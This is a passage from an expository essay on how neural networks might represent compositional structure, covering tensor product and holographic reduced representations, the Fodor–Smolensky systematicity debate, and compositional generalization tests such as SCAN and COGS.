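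Smolensky points out that the analyst assembles the vectors, and that the operation describes how the vector for a whole relates to the vectors for its parts. A network therefore doesn't have to assemble its vectors step by step, and might produce the vector for the whole tree at once.

Every extra level multiplies the size of the table by the length of the role vector. If each word has 100 numbers and each role vector has 2, a word takes 200 numbers at depth one and 102,400 at depth ten. If words and roles both have 512 numbers, one binding takes 262,144 and a binding inside a binding takes about 134 million. Smolensky suggested a fixed limit on depth. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* calls tensor products "thoroughly impractical" for this reason. Even a large language model has only tens of thousands of numbers in a hidden state,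 so it could hold a TPR of a deep tree only with very small role vectors or in some compressed form.

### Holographic reduced representations

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, describes a compressed form whose size never grows. Its binding operation, circular convolution, starts from the same table of products but adds them up in groups, along diagonals that wrap around the edges of the table. Two vectors c and x of n numbers yield a vector z of n numbers instead of n²:

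zⱼ = c₀xⱼ + c₁xⱼ₋₁ + … + cₙ₋₁xⱼ₋ₙ₊₁

where a subscript that falls below zero wraps around to the end of the vector. For example, (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have nine products, and the three groups add up to (5, 6, 1). As the result is the same size as the vectors that went into it, it can be a filler in a larger structure, which can be a filler in a still larger one.

To unbind, one convolves the result with a copy of the role vector in which all the numbers after the first are in reverse order. This returns the filler plus random-looking errors, which shrink as the vectors get longer, provided that the vectors' numbers are random and independent, with an average of zero. Plate then replaces the noisy vector with the most similar item in a clean-up memory, a separate store of all known items.

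Plate tested this in a simulation with 512 numbers per vector. The vector for "Mark ate the fish" was the sum of a vector for eating, Mark bound to the role of eater, and the fish bound to the role of thing eaten. Unbinding the eater gave a vector whose similarity to Mark was 0.62, against 0.47 for John and 0.41 for Paul. John and Paul scored high because Plate had built all the names from a shared vector for being a person. In "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", the whole sentence about Mark is a filler. Unbinding the eater directly from this longer sentence gave 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul, a much smaller gap. Extracting the inner sentence, cleaning it up, and then unbinding the eater from the clean copy was more reliable. For "John ate", which mentions no food, unbinding the thing eaten gave no similarity above 0.07.

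One can also compare these vectors without decomposing them. The vector for "John saw the fish" had a similarity of 0.71 to the vector for "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 to the vector for "The fish saw John", which has the same words in different roles.

Such a small vector can hold several pairs because it only has to identify the items, and the clean-up memory supplies their exact vectors. Picking out three pairs from a stock of 1,024 items takes about 60 bits of information, which is little for 512 numbers. The vector length needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. By Plate's approximate formula, the vector needs about 370 numbers for three pairs and about 1,060 for ten to keep the chance of any error at one in a hundred. Circular convolution also gives the same result in either order, so if a sentence about seeing is embedded in another sentence about seeing, the agent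 of the object can get mixed up with the object of the agent. Shuffling the numbers of the two vectors in different ways before binding them prevents this.

### One family of codes

Plate's scheme belongs to a family called vector symbolic architectures. Their binding operations, as *Attention as Binding* (2025) lists them, include circular convolution, elementwise multiplication and XOR, which compares two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. McCoy and colleagues state that all the major schemes are special cases of a linearly transformed TPR, which has the form

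W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ) + b

where W is a fixed matrix that turns the table of products into a vector, and b is a fixed vector.

This works because each scheme binds by multiplying filler numbers with role numbers, and the tensor product already contains every such product. A suitable W selects or adds up the products that the scheme uses. For circular convolution, W adds the products along each wrapped diagonal. For elementwise multiplication, it keeps only the main diagonal. For example, the tensor product of (1, 2) and (0.6, 0.8) is [[0.6, 0.8], [1.2, 1.6]], and its diagonal (0.6, 1.6) is their elementwise product. XOR is also elementwise multiplication if the bit 0 is written as +1 and the bit 1 as −1. Some schemes then round their sums back to bits, which no linear transformation can do.

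The compressed schemes do not guarantee exact unbinding, because W may discard information that unbinding needs. W does let researchers fit a TPR to a hidden state of any size, even if the network has stretched or rotated the code. But a successful fit does not show which member of the family the network uses. McCoy and colleagues accept this, since their hypothesis concerns only the operations that the whole family shares, binding by multiplication and combining by addition.

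### What a TPR predicts about unseen pairs

One could also represent "cats chase dogs" by adding unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and dogs-as-object. A TPR, with its table written as one long list, is also a sum of vectors for such pairs, so it is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. But in a TPR, the vectors for different pairs are related to each other.

In a TPR, the vectors for cats-as-subject, dogs-as-subject and dogs-as-object determine the vector for cats-as-object. They would not if the vectors for different pairs were unrelated. With the overlapping roles from the earlier example, the three known tables are [[1, 0], [2, 0]], [[3, 0], [1, 0]] and [[1.8, 2.4], [0.6, 0.8]]. The two subject tables show how cats differs from dogs, and the two dogs tables show how object differs from subject, so cats-as-object must be [[0.6, 0.8], [1.2, 1.6]].

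This sharing also saves space. Ten thousand words and twenty positions make 200,000 pairs. Giving each pair its own unrelated vector in a hidden state of 4,000 numbers would take 800 million numbers. A transformed TPR with 100 numbers per word and 10 per role takes about 5 million, most of them in W.

However, this difference disappears if the word and role vectors have too many dimensions. If every word and every role has its own dimension, the table has 200,000 entries, one for each pair. W can then map each entry to any vector, so the TPR is equivalent to the list of unrelated vectors. A TPR's fit to the pairs used to construct it is therefore not evidence of shared structure on its own.

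McCoy and colleagues deal with this by leaving some pairs out when they fit a TPR to a network's vectors. In one experiment on letter sequences, they fit the TPR to sequences that never have C in third place, then test whether it gives the right vector for sequences that do. They compare its success rate with a demanding baseline, which assumes no shared structure but still puts the letters from familiar pairs in their proper places and guesses the order of the rest. With n unfamiliar pairs, the chance of guessing correctly is 1/n!, or one in six for three pairs. They also check the test on networks whose codes they designed themselves. The fitted TPR extends to new pairs when the code binds words to roles systematically, but not otherwise.

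They leave the pairs out when fitting the TPR but include them when training the network. A good result therefore shows that the network's vectors for pairs in its training data share a structure, but the network might still fail on a pair it wasn't trained on.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) gives a smaller example of vectors with shared factors, from a transformer trained only on lists of moves in Othello, a board game with 64 squares. Linear probes can decode from the transformer's hidden state whether each square is empty, holds a piece of the player to move, or holds an opponent's piece. These probes use 192 separate directions of 512 numbers each, or 98,304 numbers in all. Lee and colleagues replaced them with a single TPR probe, which has a vector of 52 numbers for each square and a vector of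 2 numbers for each of the three states. It reached the same 99% accuracy with 56,582 numbers in all.

The TPR probe's saving is smaller than it looks. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the probe's answer, so two directions per square would be enough. Those 128 directions would take 65,536 numbers, and the TPR probe uses about 14% fewer. The squares do share some structure, but using 52 dimensions for 64 squares is not much compression, and a parameter count is weaker evidence than correct predictions for pairs left out of the fit.

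### A transformer built to run symbolic programs

A transformer can compute with tensor-product codes even though it has no built-in operation for tensor products. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) show this by constructing one in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. They wrote a programming language for manipulating symbols and a compiler that translates programs in that language into the weights of a transformer.

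The main task Smolensky and colleagues use is to infer a pattern from one example and apply it to new material. The prompt pairs "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)" and then gives "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The correct continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". They also use strings of random symbols in random patterns, to rule out help from knowledge of English.

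A program in their language is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. Every token carries a set of variables, such as its symbol, its position and the part of the pattern it belongs to. A rule might copy a value between two tokens when a variable of one matches a variable of the other. Attention heads suit this well because they select tokens by comparing a vector from the current token, the query, with a vector from each candidate, the key. In the compiled transformer, attention is all or nothing, so a head copies a value only when the match is perfect.

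The basic version has a separate set of units for each variable. In an appendix, Smolensky and colleagues prove that the method also works with dense TPRs, in which the variables are roles, their values are fillers, and every unit can help code every variable. The role vectors must be orthogonal, and all vectors must have length 1. Each variable then adds 1 to the dot product of the query's and key's TPRs if its two values agree, and less if they differ. Dividing the dot product by the number of variables therefore gives 1 only for a perfect match. For example, if three of four variables agree and the values of the fourth have a similarity of 0.9, the result is 0.975 and the rule does not apply.

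To change a variable's value, the network unbinds the old value, subtracts it from the new one, binds the difference to the role, and adds the result. For example, if the matrix [[1, 3], [2, 1]] represents "cats chase dogs", adding [[2, 0], [−1, 0]] replaces cats with dogs as the subject and leaves the object unchanged. The result is [[3, 3], [1, 1]], with dogs in both roles.

Smolensky and colleagues also prove that their language is Turing universal, meaning it can express any computation a computer can perform. This settles little in the old debate, because Fodor and Pylyshyn had always accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine. The more informative result is that attention can follow rules over dense codes in which no variable has its own units. A language model could therefore manipulate symbols even if no one finds separate registers in it.

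The proof is about a modified transformer with all-or-nothing attention. A group of its layers can run repeatedly until nothing changes, and variables from the last layer at one token can pass to the first layer at the next. Ordinary language models have neither feature. Smolensky and colleagues explicitly set aside how training produces this ability and how real language models exercise it, but offer their design as a source of precise hypotheses about both. The proof also doesn't provide the explanation Fodor and McLaughlin demanded of why systematicity is necessary, since the same compiler would just as faithfully translate a program that handles "cats chase dogs" and fails on "dogs chase cats".

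## Whether such structure explains behaviour or only describes an implementation

A fixed operation can recover the vector for cats from the matrix for "cats chase dogs", but this doesn't show that the vector influences what a network does with the matrix. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin reply to Smolensky that he has not escaped the 1988 dilemma of either leaving systematicity unexplained or merely implementing a classical system.

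### Whether a part that is not there can be a cause

Their main objection is that a TPR's constituents are not tokened, or physically present, when the TPR is. The argument runs:

1. A process can respond only to what is physically present.
2. A TPR can be present without the vectors for its constituents.
3. So a process that works on a TPR cannot respond to its constituents.
4. Systematicity requires processes that respond to constituents.
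5. So TPRs do not explain systematicity.

Aydede (1997) writes in *Language of Thought* that Fodor and McLaughlin seem willing to grant that tensor product representations have constituents in an extended sense, but that they also accuse Smolensky of confusing having a structure with representing one. A photograph of a staircase, for example, represents steps without having any.

The problem is the inference to step 3. The voltage in a radio antenna at any moment is the sum of the signals from every station in range. No part of the antenna holds a single station's signal, yet a tuner can still select one station. In the same way, the right unbinding vector returns the subject whatever the object is.

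Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that a radio's tuner separates a station's signal first, and only the separated signal drives the loudspeaker. If a network always had to extract constituents before using them, those constituents would be physically present when it used them. Chalmers concedes that such a network would in effect implement classical symbol processing. The dispute is therefore about whether a process can use constituents without first extracting them. Aydede observes that Fodor and McLaughlin treat this as impossible by a law of nature rather than by logic, and support the claim mainly by asking how else a process could use constituents.

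The algebra of TPRs supplies an answer. Take the earlier example with overlapping roles, where subject is (1, 0) and object is (0.6, 0.8), and multiply the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by one fixed matrix:

[[2.8, 2.4], [2.6, 0.8]] × [[0.6, 0.8], [0.8, −0.6]] = [[3.6, 0.8], [2.2, 1.6]]

The result is exactly the TPR of "dogs chase cats". Each of its numbers is a weighted sum of two numbers in the original, so one layer of ordinary units could compute it, and no unit ever holds a number from the vector for cats or dogs on its own. The same matrix reverses the roles of any two animals because it turns the subject vector into the object vector and vice versa, whatever fills the roles. This explanation refers to fillers and roles, whereas a list of the four weighted sums would predict the same numbers without showing why the reversal works for every pair of animals.

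Fodor and McLaughlin also object that a vector has no unique decomposition. The simpler matrix [[1, 3], [2, 1]] equals cats ⊗ (1, 0) plus dogs ⊗ (0, 1), but it also equals (2, 1.5) ⊗ (1, 1) plus (−1, 0.5) ⊗ (1, −1). Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answers that a sentence has no unique decomposition either, since one could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical machine is wired to cut at the spaces, just as a tensor product network is wired to recover its own fillers and roles. This is a good answer for a network whose designer chose the vectors, but in a trained network nobody chose them, so an investigator has to find out which decomposition the network's later operations use.

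In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) attacks a later version of Smolensky's position, in which vectors encode classical trees. The structure of the trees is said to explain compositionality "acausally", while only the units' activations cause anything. Fodor compares this to the offer of a free lunch. His suspicion is fair if the trees are only labels, since one can assign trees to any collection of distinct vectors by drawing up a list. But in a TPR, a single matrix extracts the right branch of every tree. We can therefore use the tree to work out what the network would have done if a different word had been on that branch, which we couldn't do with a list of labels.

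### Structure without concatenation

The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1990) gave this alternative a general form. A code has concatenative compositionality if the tokens of the parts are literally inside the token of the whole, as words are inside a written sentence. It has functional compositionality if general, effective and reliable processes can produce the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole. Every practical concatenative code is also functional, but some functional codes are not concatenative.

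Gödel numbering, a device from logic, shows that a representation can encode a sentence's structure without having parts that correspond to its words. If cats are 1 and dogs are 2, a sentence can be coded as 2 to the power of its subject times 3 to the power of its object. "Cats chase dogs" becomes 2¹ × 3² = 18, and "dogs chase cats" becomes 2² × 3¹ = 12. Factorising 18 recovers both animals and their roles, although neither of its digits corresponds to a cat or a dog.

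Van Gelder thought that the real difference between classicists and connectionists was in how they implement compositional structure. Aydede points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by its combinatorial structure and by operations that respond to that structure, and neither condition requires concatenation. A network that meets both conditions without concatenation therefore still has a language of thought, the system of structured mental symbols that classicists believe in. On this view, connectionists cannot escape the dilemma by avoiding concatenation, but Fodor and McLaughlin's objection about tokening also fails.

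Lormand defends the classical position with a testable claim about van Gelder's networks. The argument uses an analogy with clerks in the head who write thoughts on blackboards as sentences, and who save space by storing each sentence as a single arbitrary sign. The signs have no parts, but the clerks must expand them before drawing any inference. Lormand argues that the networks' compact codes are abbreviations of the same kind. On this view, to plan breakfast from the code for "there is a cup with coffee and white sugar", a network would first have to regenerate separate symbols for the cup, the coffee and the sugar and keep track of how they go together.

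### Chalmers's experiment on passive sentences

Chalmers's experiment, first published in 1990, tests whether a network can work on compact codes directly. It uses active sentences like "John loves Michael" and their passives, such as "Michael is loved by John". Five choices each for subject, verb and object give 125 sentences of each kind.

One network, a recursive auto-associative memory designed by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack, learns to compress the sentences by reproducing its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Each word is a pattern over 13 units, with one unit per word. The network takes three such patterns side by side, compresses these 39 numbers to 13, and expands them back to 39. The compressed code is the same size as the code for a word, so it can serve as an input to another round of compression. An active sentence needs one round, but for a passive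 the network first compresses phrases such as "is loved" and then combines their codes with the code for "Michael". After training on all 250 sentences, the network decoded every one correctly.

A separate network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, learned to turn the code of an active sentence into the code of its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs, then gave it the codes of the other 50 active sentences. The compression network decoded all 50 outputs into the correct passives. Training from passive to active also gave perfect results on new sentences. Chalmers points out that a network that had merely memorised its 75 pairs would have done no better than chance on the rest.

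The transformation network never receives the words separately or has to output them separately. This is strong evidence against the claim that every structure-sensitive process must begin by decomposing its input, but the network's 13 hidden units might still learn to separate the words, and the test scores don't show what those units do. The matrix that swaps cats and dogs has no hidden layer, so it shows more clearly that a process can use structure without extracting it. Neither case shows that a network can do all its reasoning this way. Passivisation rearranges a single sentence, whereas Lormand's breakfast planner has to combine one thought with others.

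The experiment is less informative about systematicity. Each name is the subject of 25 active sentences and the object of 25, so a random selection of 75 for training almost certainly includes every name in both positions. The test sentences are new, but they put names in positions the network has already seen them in. A network could pass by using unrelated vectors for John-as-subject and John-as-object and learning separately what happens to each when a sentence becomes passive. Such a representation is close to the set of features that Fodor and Pylyshyn had already rejected. The experiment would have needed a name that never appeared as an object in training to test whether the network treats a name as the same element in both roles.

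The compression network had also seen the test sentences. Niklasson and Linaker (2000), in *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, report that it generalised only to a limited extent when it learned from a random sample of the sentences. They attribute this to the word codes, which used one unit per word and so did not mark two names as the same kind of thing. When they used distributed codes that captured what words of the same class, such as nouns or verbs, have in common, they reached 100% on the same task after training on 30% of the sentences. The better codes made the network more systematic, but the experimenters supplied them. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) remarks that it was generally unclear whether models like these met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

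### What makes an implementation "mere"

If a network does contain a symbol system, Fodor and Pylyshyn would call the network a mere implementation of it. The usual way to understand this phrase comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level concerns which function the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations it uses and the steps that transform them. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, two calculators may both add, one in base ten and the other in base two, and either could be made of gears or transistors.

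*Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) objects to an argument people use against neural networks. They reason that if psychology is about algorithms, and many physical systems can run the same algorithm, psychologists can ignore what the system is made of. They then classify the network as an implementation and conclude that studying it reveals nothing about cognition. But this assumes an answer to one of the questions in dispute, which was whether networks are implementations or rival algorithms. In principle a network can approximate any function, including one that a symbolic theory specifies, so finding that a network computes the function doesn't settle which algorithm it uses.

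The levels are also relative. Aydede describes how a Pascal program runs on assembly language, which runs on machine code. A Pascal programmer would regard assembly as an implementation, but a circuit designer would regard it as software. A TPR likewise implements a tree, but it is still an abstract code that could run on many kinds of hardware. Discovering that a network binds words to roles by multiplication, and reverses them with one matrix, reveals something about its algorithm.

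Under Guarini's strict definition, a lower-level account implements a higher-level one if and only if the higher level gives a complete, precise and algorithmic account of how the system changes over time. If this condition holds, the higher level is enough to predict the outputs. Otherwise, some of the behaviour can't be explained in terms of symbols. Even when the condition holds, someone who wants to know how the system learns or breaks needs to look at the lower level too. McCoy and colleagues note that a symbol system running on a neural network might lose accuracy gradually under noise instead of failing outright. It might also be easier to learn from data, because training can adjust the network's weights by small amounts.

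### Symbols as a limit

Smolensky held that Guarini's condition usually fails. His *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) compares the relation between symbolic models and networks to that between classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics describes planets and billiard balls extremely well, but quantum mechanics is more exact, and the classical laws emerge from it as an approximation under certain conditions. Similarly, rules about symbols would describe a network well under some conditions, but only the equations for individual units would describe it exactly. On this view, which McCoy and colleagues call limitivism, networks approach symbol systems in the limit but realise them only approximately.

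Guarini uses a thought experiment in which every neuron works perfectly to show that the point does not depend on noisy hardware. If the neurons implement a classical system, an account of the symbols predicts everything the system does. If they form the kind of network Smolensky had in mind, an account of its representations still leaves out some of the behaviour, and only the unit-level account is complete. Guarini calls this a split-level architecture. Crosstalk is a simple example, because it occurs even when every unit computes its sum correctly.

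Fodor and McLaughlin were not persuaded by the appeal to lower levels. They replied that chemistry remains a legitimate science even if quantum mechanics is more precise. This is true, but Smolensky can accept it. The disagreement is about whether the symbolic theory is complete at its own level, and an approximate theory may be worth keeping without being complete. One could also object to Smolensky that perhaps symbols don't exist, just as classical mechanics is strictly false if quantum mechanics is right. But a theory that is false in general can still explain some things, as classical mechanics explains eclipses, provided that one knows where it works and how large its errors are.

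Limitivism needs the same kind of detail, or it would be compatible with any mixture of success and failure. McCoy and colleagues take the imperfect accuracy of their symbolic approximations to language models as support for limitivism, but they leave open which limit matters. Their candidates include the amount of training, network size, numerical precision and the absence of noise. Each would imply a different prediction about when the errors should shrink.

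### Networks without separate beliefs

Eliminativists draw a more radical conclusion, though the term has two uses here. *From Frege to chatGPT* associates eliminativism with the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, whose 1990 paper is about beliefs. McCoy and colleagues use the term for the view that networks allow cognitive science to do without symbols. The two uses are connected, because a belief that causes behaviour as a distinct item is much like a stored symbol.

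Ramsey, Stich and Garon start from how people explain actions. Suppose Alice believes that she can send e-mail from her office and that her research assistant is there. She could have gone to the office because of either belief, but it makes sense to say that she went because of the first and that the second played no part. Everyday psychology thus treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain, lose or act on them one at a time.

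They then trained a small network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur" true or false. The network stored all the propositions in the same weights, and every weight contributed to many judgements, so they argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused a given output. They trained another network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights all differed from the first network's, and the two networks had no evident physical feature in common that could be the belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them.

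The argument moves too quickly from shared weights to inseparable contents. A TPR's matrix can also serve as a set of connection weights, which return cats when given the vector that reads out the subject, and dogs when given the one for the object. To replace dogs with cats as the object in [[2.8, 2.4], [2.6, 0.8]], add the difference between the two animals bound to the object role:

[[2.8, 2.4], [2.6, 0.8]] + [[−1.2, −1.6], [0.6, 0.8]] = [[1.6, 0.8], [3.2, 1.6]]

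All four weights have changed, but reading out the subject with (1, −0.75) still returns (1, 2), the exact vector for cats. Items can therefore share every weight and still be functionally discrete. Whether they are discrete in a particular network depends on how the network stores them, and one cannot tell this from how tangled the weights look.

### Causal systematicity

Martin Davies, a philosopher, proposed a more precise condition on the inner workings of a system. Davies had argued in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* that there is an apparent tension between networks and people's ordinary conception of themselves as thinkers. As Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains, Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge covers rules that a system doesn't store as explicit statements but that nevertheless describe what causes its behaviour. It has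 three conditions:

1. The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
2. Its processing is causally systematic. If several input–output pairs share a pattern, one component of the system is a common cause of all of them.
3. Inputs of the same kind share a property that makes the system process them through that common component.

Budding illustrates the central condition with a network that completes sentences about landmarks. The network might use one mechanism for every correct answer about the Eiffel Tower, or it might have memorised each sentence separately. Its answers would be the same in both cases, but changing the shared mechanism would alter every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised sentence would alter only that answer. Causal systematicity therefore makes it possible to test by experiment whether a rule explains a system's behaviour or only describes it.

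Davies denied that networks with distributed codes could meet the third condition, because the pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", leaving no shared property to engage a common mechanism. Budding responds by weakening the condition to require only that similar inputs have nearby vectors and that the network process nearby vectors alike. For a repeated word, even the original condition holds at the start of a transformer, which looks up the same vector for a given token wherever it occurs. The weaker condition matters for paraphrases with different words, and for later layers, where context has changed the vectors. But two nearby vectors can fall on opposite sides of a threshold in a later unit, so closeness doesn't guarantee a common cause, and we need separate evidence that the network processes them alike.

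Budding finds some in a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who wanted to find where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's activations until it gave the wrong answer, then restored them place by place to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to the small networks in the middle layers that process each token separately. They then changed the weights in one layer by adding the outer product of two vectors, much like the edit to the matrix above, so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases and mostly didn't affect unrelated facts.

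These results count against Ramsey, Stich and Garon's view that a network's stored facts are always inseparable. They are weaker evidence that the investigators had found the original common cause. Budding notes that the edits did not always carry over to paraphrases and sometimes affected other facts, and that Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits at other places worked about as well. An edit can succeed by overriding a fact downstream of where the model stores it.

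The pattern also differs from the one at issue in the systematicity debate. A model with a separate mechanism for every fact would be causally systematic with respect to paraphrases of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Explaining why a model can handle both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would require a common cause for sentences about cats in either role, and another for sentences in which different animals fill the same role.

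### Whether the dilemma leaves out an option

In a talk at the Australian National University, Raphaël Millière called the choice between unstructured codes and mere implementation a false dichotomy. Millière argues that modern networks compute over representations with constituents, in ways that don't depend on the particular content, and that they can generalise to new combinations much as people do. Yet nobody builds symbols or rules into them, and they bind variables in a fuzzy way, through attention, rather than by joining discrete symbols.

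Attention can be fuzzy. A classical machine that looks up the subject retrieves either cats or something else, whereas an attention head usually gives some weight to every token available to it. If it gives 0.95 to cats and 0.05 to dogs, it retrieves 0.95 × (1, 2) + 0.05 × (3, 1) = (1.1, 1.95), which is nearly cats. Later layers may treat this as cats, or the small error may affect them. Training can adjust the proportions gradually. The transformer that Smolensky and colleagues compiled from symbolic rules needed all-or-nothing attention to prevent such mixtures.

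Whether this is a third option depends on what "classical" means. On Aydede's definition, a network has a language of thought if it has structured representations and operations that respond to them, however it binds its variables. If a classical system must also have physically present constituents, or follow its rules exactly, Millière's networks are not classical. The name matters less than whether the network has reusable parts, whether those parts influence behaviour, how exact they are, and whether the network separates them before using them. An investigator can ask each of these questions separately.

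### What each position predicts

Most of the philosophers were writing about minds or small models, so one has to work out what their views imply for large trained networks. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) does this for implementationalism, the view that a network can be systematic only by realising a symbol system. On this view, networks should succeed at compositional problems only if engineers explicitly build symbolic mechanisms into them. But the evidence the paper reviews suggests that networks without built-in symbolic mechanisms may be able to reproduce compositional behaviour. The paper also criticises defenders of symbols for often saying that a successful network might be implementing them, without predicting anything from this.

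A more defensible version of the implementationalist view is that training itself produces the symbol system. We would then expect the network to contain reusable constituents and exact rules, even though nobody put them there. The table marks which predictions each view's proponents or expositors state and which are inferred from the view. All entries in the last column are inferences.

| Position | What an investigator should find | What would count against it |
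|---|---|---|
| Implementationalism | Stated: a symbol system in any network that is systematic. Inferred: the same constituent serves in every role, and rules over constituents predict all the behaviour apart from memory limits and faults. | A reliably systematic network with no constituents, or with regular errors that no account in terms of symbols predicts. |
| Eliminativism | Stated: symbolic descriptions are rough and often misleading, and stored beliefs are not functionally discrete. Inferred: editing a supposed constituent has scattered effects that depend on the context. | Edits to one constituent that change behaviour as the symbolic account predicts, across many contexts, and leave the rest alone. |
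| Limitivism | Stated: symbolic structure that influences behaviour but is only approximate. Inferred: the errors have a pattern and shrink as the network approaches a specified limit. | Exact symbols in networks far from any limit, or errors that stay the same size however close to the limit the network gets. |
| Functional compositionality | Stated: general and reliable ways to build codes and recover their parts, although the codes do not contain the parts. Inferred: later operations can work on the codes directly. | Recovery that works only by a separate rule for each sentence, or a network that always writes the parts out before using them. |

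Functional compositionality is compatible with limitivism and, on Aydede's definition, with implementationalism. It concerns how the parts are present, whereas the other two views differ over whether the network realises them exactly or only approximately. Predictive edits would therefore count against eliminativism but would not decide between the other views. To test Lormand's claim, one could find when a network uses a compact code and check whether separate vectors for the parts always appear first.

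Finding tidy relations among a network's codes would not be enough to show that it has functional compositionality. McCoy and colleagues give the example of word2vec, an older program that learns one vector per word. Researchers reported that its vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to its vector for "queen". Even if this is right, a program trained on text without "queen" would have no useful vector for that word, because it looks vectors up in a table and doesn't calculate one word's vector from others. The relation describes the table that training produced but plays no part in how the program gets a vector. A network might likewise have well-structured codes for the combinations in its training data but no general process for producing codes for new combinations.

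If a symbolic approximation predicts a network's behaviour 90% of the time, the network may be only approximately symbolic, or the investigator may have chosen the wrong roles. For example, if a network codes letters by their distance from the end of a word, an approximation that counts from the beginning will fit badly. An implementationalist should expect the errors to disappear once someone finds the right roles. A limitivist who attributes the errors to crosstalk should expect some to remain, to become more frequent as the network binds more items at once, and to become rarer in networks with more dimensions.

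## Evidence from behaviour on new combinations

Researchers can test one consequence of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument by looking only at a network's behaviour. *From Frege to chatGPT* points out that if networks lack constituents, they should do worse than people on tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts. Connectionists responded with networks that handled sentences missing from their training data, though the strength of this evidence depends on how much those sentences differed from the ones in training.

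### Hadley's three levels

In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, Hadley (1992) distinguished three levels of systematicity by what a network must be trained on to handle a new sentence.

A weakly systematic network can handle a new sentence only if each word appeared in the same position during training. After training on "cats chase dogs", "dogs chase mice" and "mice chase cats", it can handle "cats chase mice", because "cats" has already appeared as a subject and "mice" as an object.

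A quasi-systematic network can also handle new sentences with a clause inside them, under a similar restriction. For example, it can process "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" only if Tom was the object of a simple sentence in its training, such as "Jane saw Tom".

A strongly systematic network can handle a word in a position where the word never occurred in training. Hadley's example is a child at the zoo who asks what an otter is. Her mother points and says "this is an otter", and soon the child remarks that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard the word as a subject. Hadley's 1994 version of the definition also requires success with new positions inside embedded clauses, as Phillips notes in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*

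Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic and that the well-known networks of the time had shown only weak systematicity. For example, Mark St. John and James McClelland trained a network on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences possible in a small language, and it interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. But each noun filled each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so training could have missed a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were in the test set. That is practically impossible if the experimenters chose the test sentences at random. Chalmers's network for passive sentences fails to show strong systematicity for the same reason.

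Phillips explains why some networks cannot generalise to new combinations. Suppose a network has a separate output unit for each word in each position, and Mary never appears as an object in training. Training then only teaches the unit for Mary as object to stay off. What the network learns about Mary as a subject doesn't help, because that knowledge is in other weights. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time through the same weights, avoids this problem. Phillips trained one to repeat pairs drawn from five items, one of which never appeared second in training. After 200 training pairs it repeated the withheld combinations perfectly, but after 50 it averaged only 76%. Phillips also tested whether networks could answer questions about pairs, and concluded from both tasks that neither kind of network is systematic.

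### Withholding combinations on purpose

Researchers test strong systematicity by generating sentences from a small grammar and keeping some combinations out of training. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, did this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network must translate each command into a sequence of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes two jumps. Lake and Baroni split the commands into training and test sets in three ways and trained many recurrent networks on each split.

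The first split put a random 80% of the commands in the training set, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this tests only weak systematicity, since every word probably appears in every position during training.

In the second experiment, the training commands needed at most 22 actions, and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. Its score rose to 60.2% when the experimenters made it produce the right number of actions, so many of its errors came from stopping too early.

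The third division comes closest to Hadley's otter example. In training, the network saw "jump" only on its own, but it saw every combination of the other verbs. It then had to carry out commands like "jump twice", and the best network scored 1.2%. The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3%, probably because the network had already seen how a left turn fits into longer sequences in commands such as "walk left". Yet one of the networks that did well on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

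In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) moved closer to natural language by training networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas that state who did what to whom. The training set uses "hedgehog" as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but never as an object, as in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog". This is one of 21 kinds of combination withheld from training. Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on ordinary new sentences, but averaged only 16–35% on the withheld combinations.

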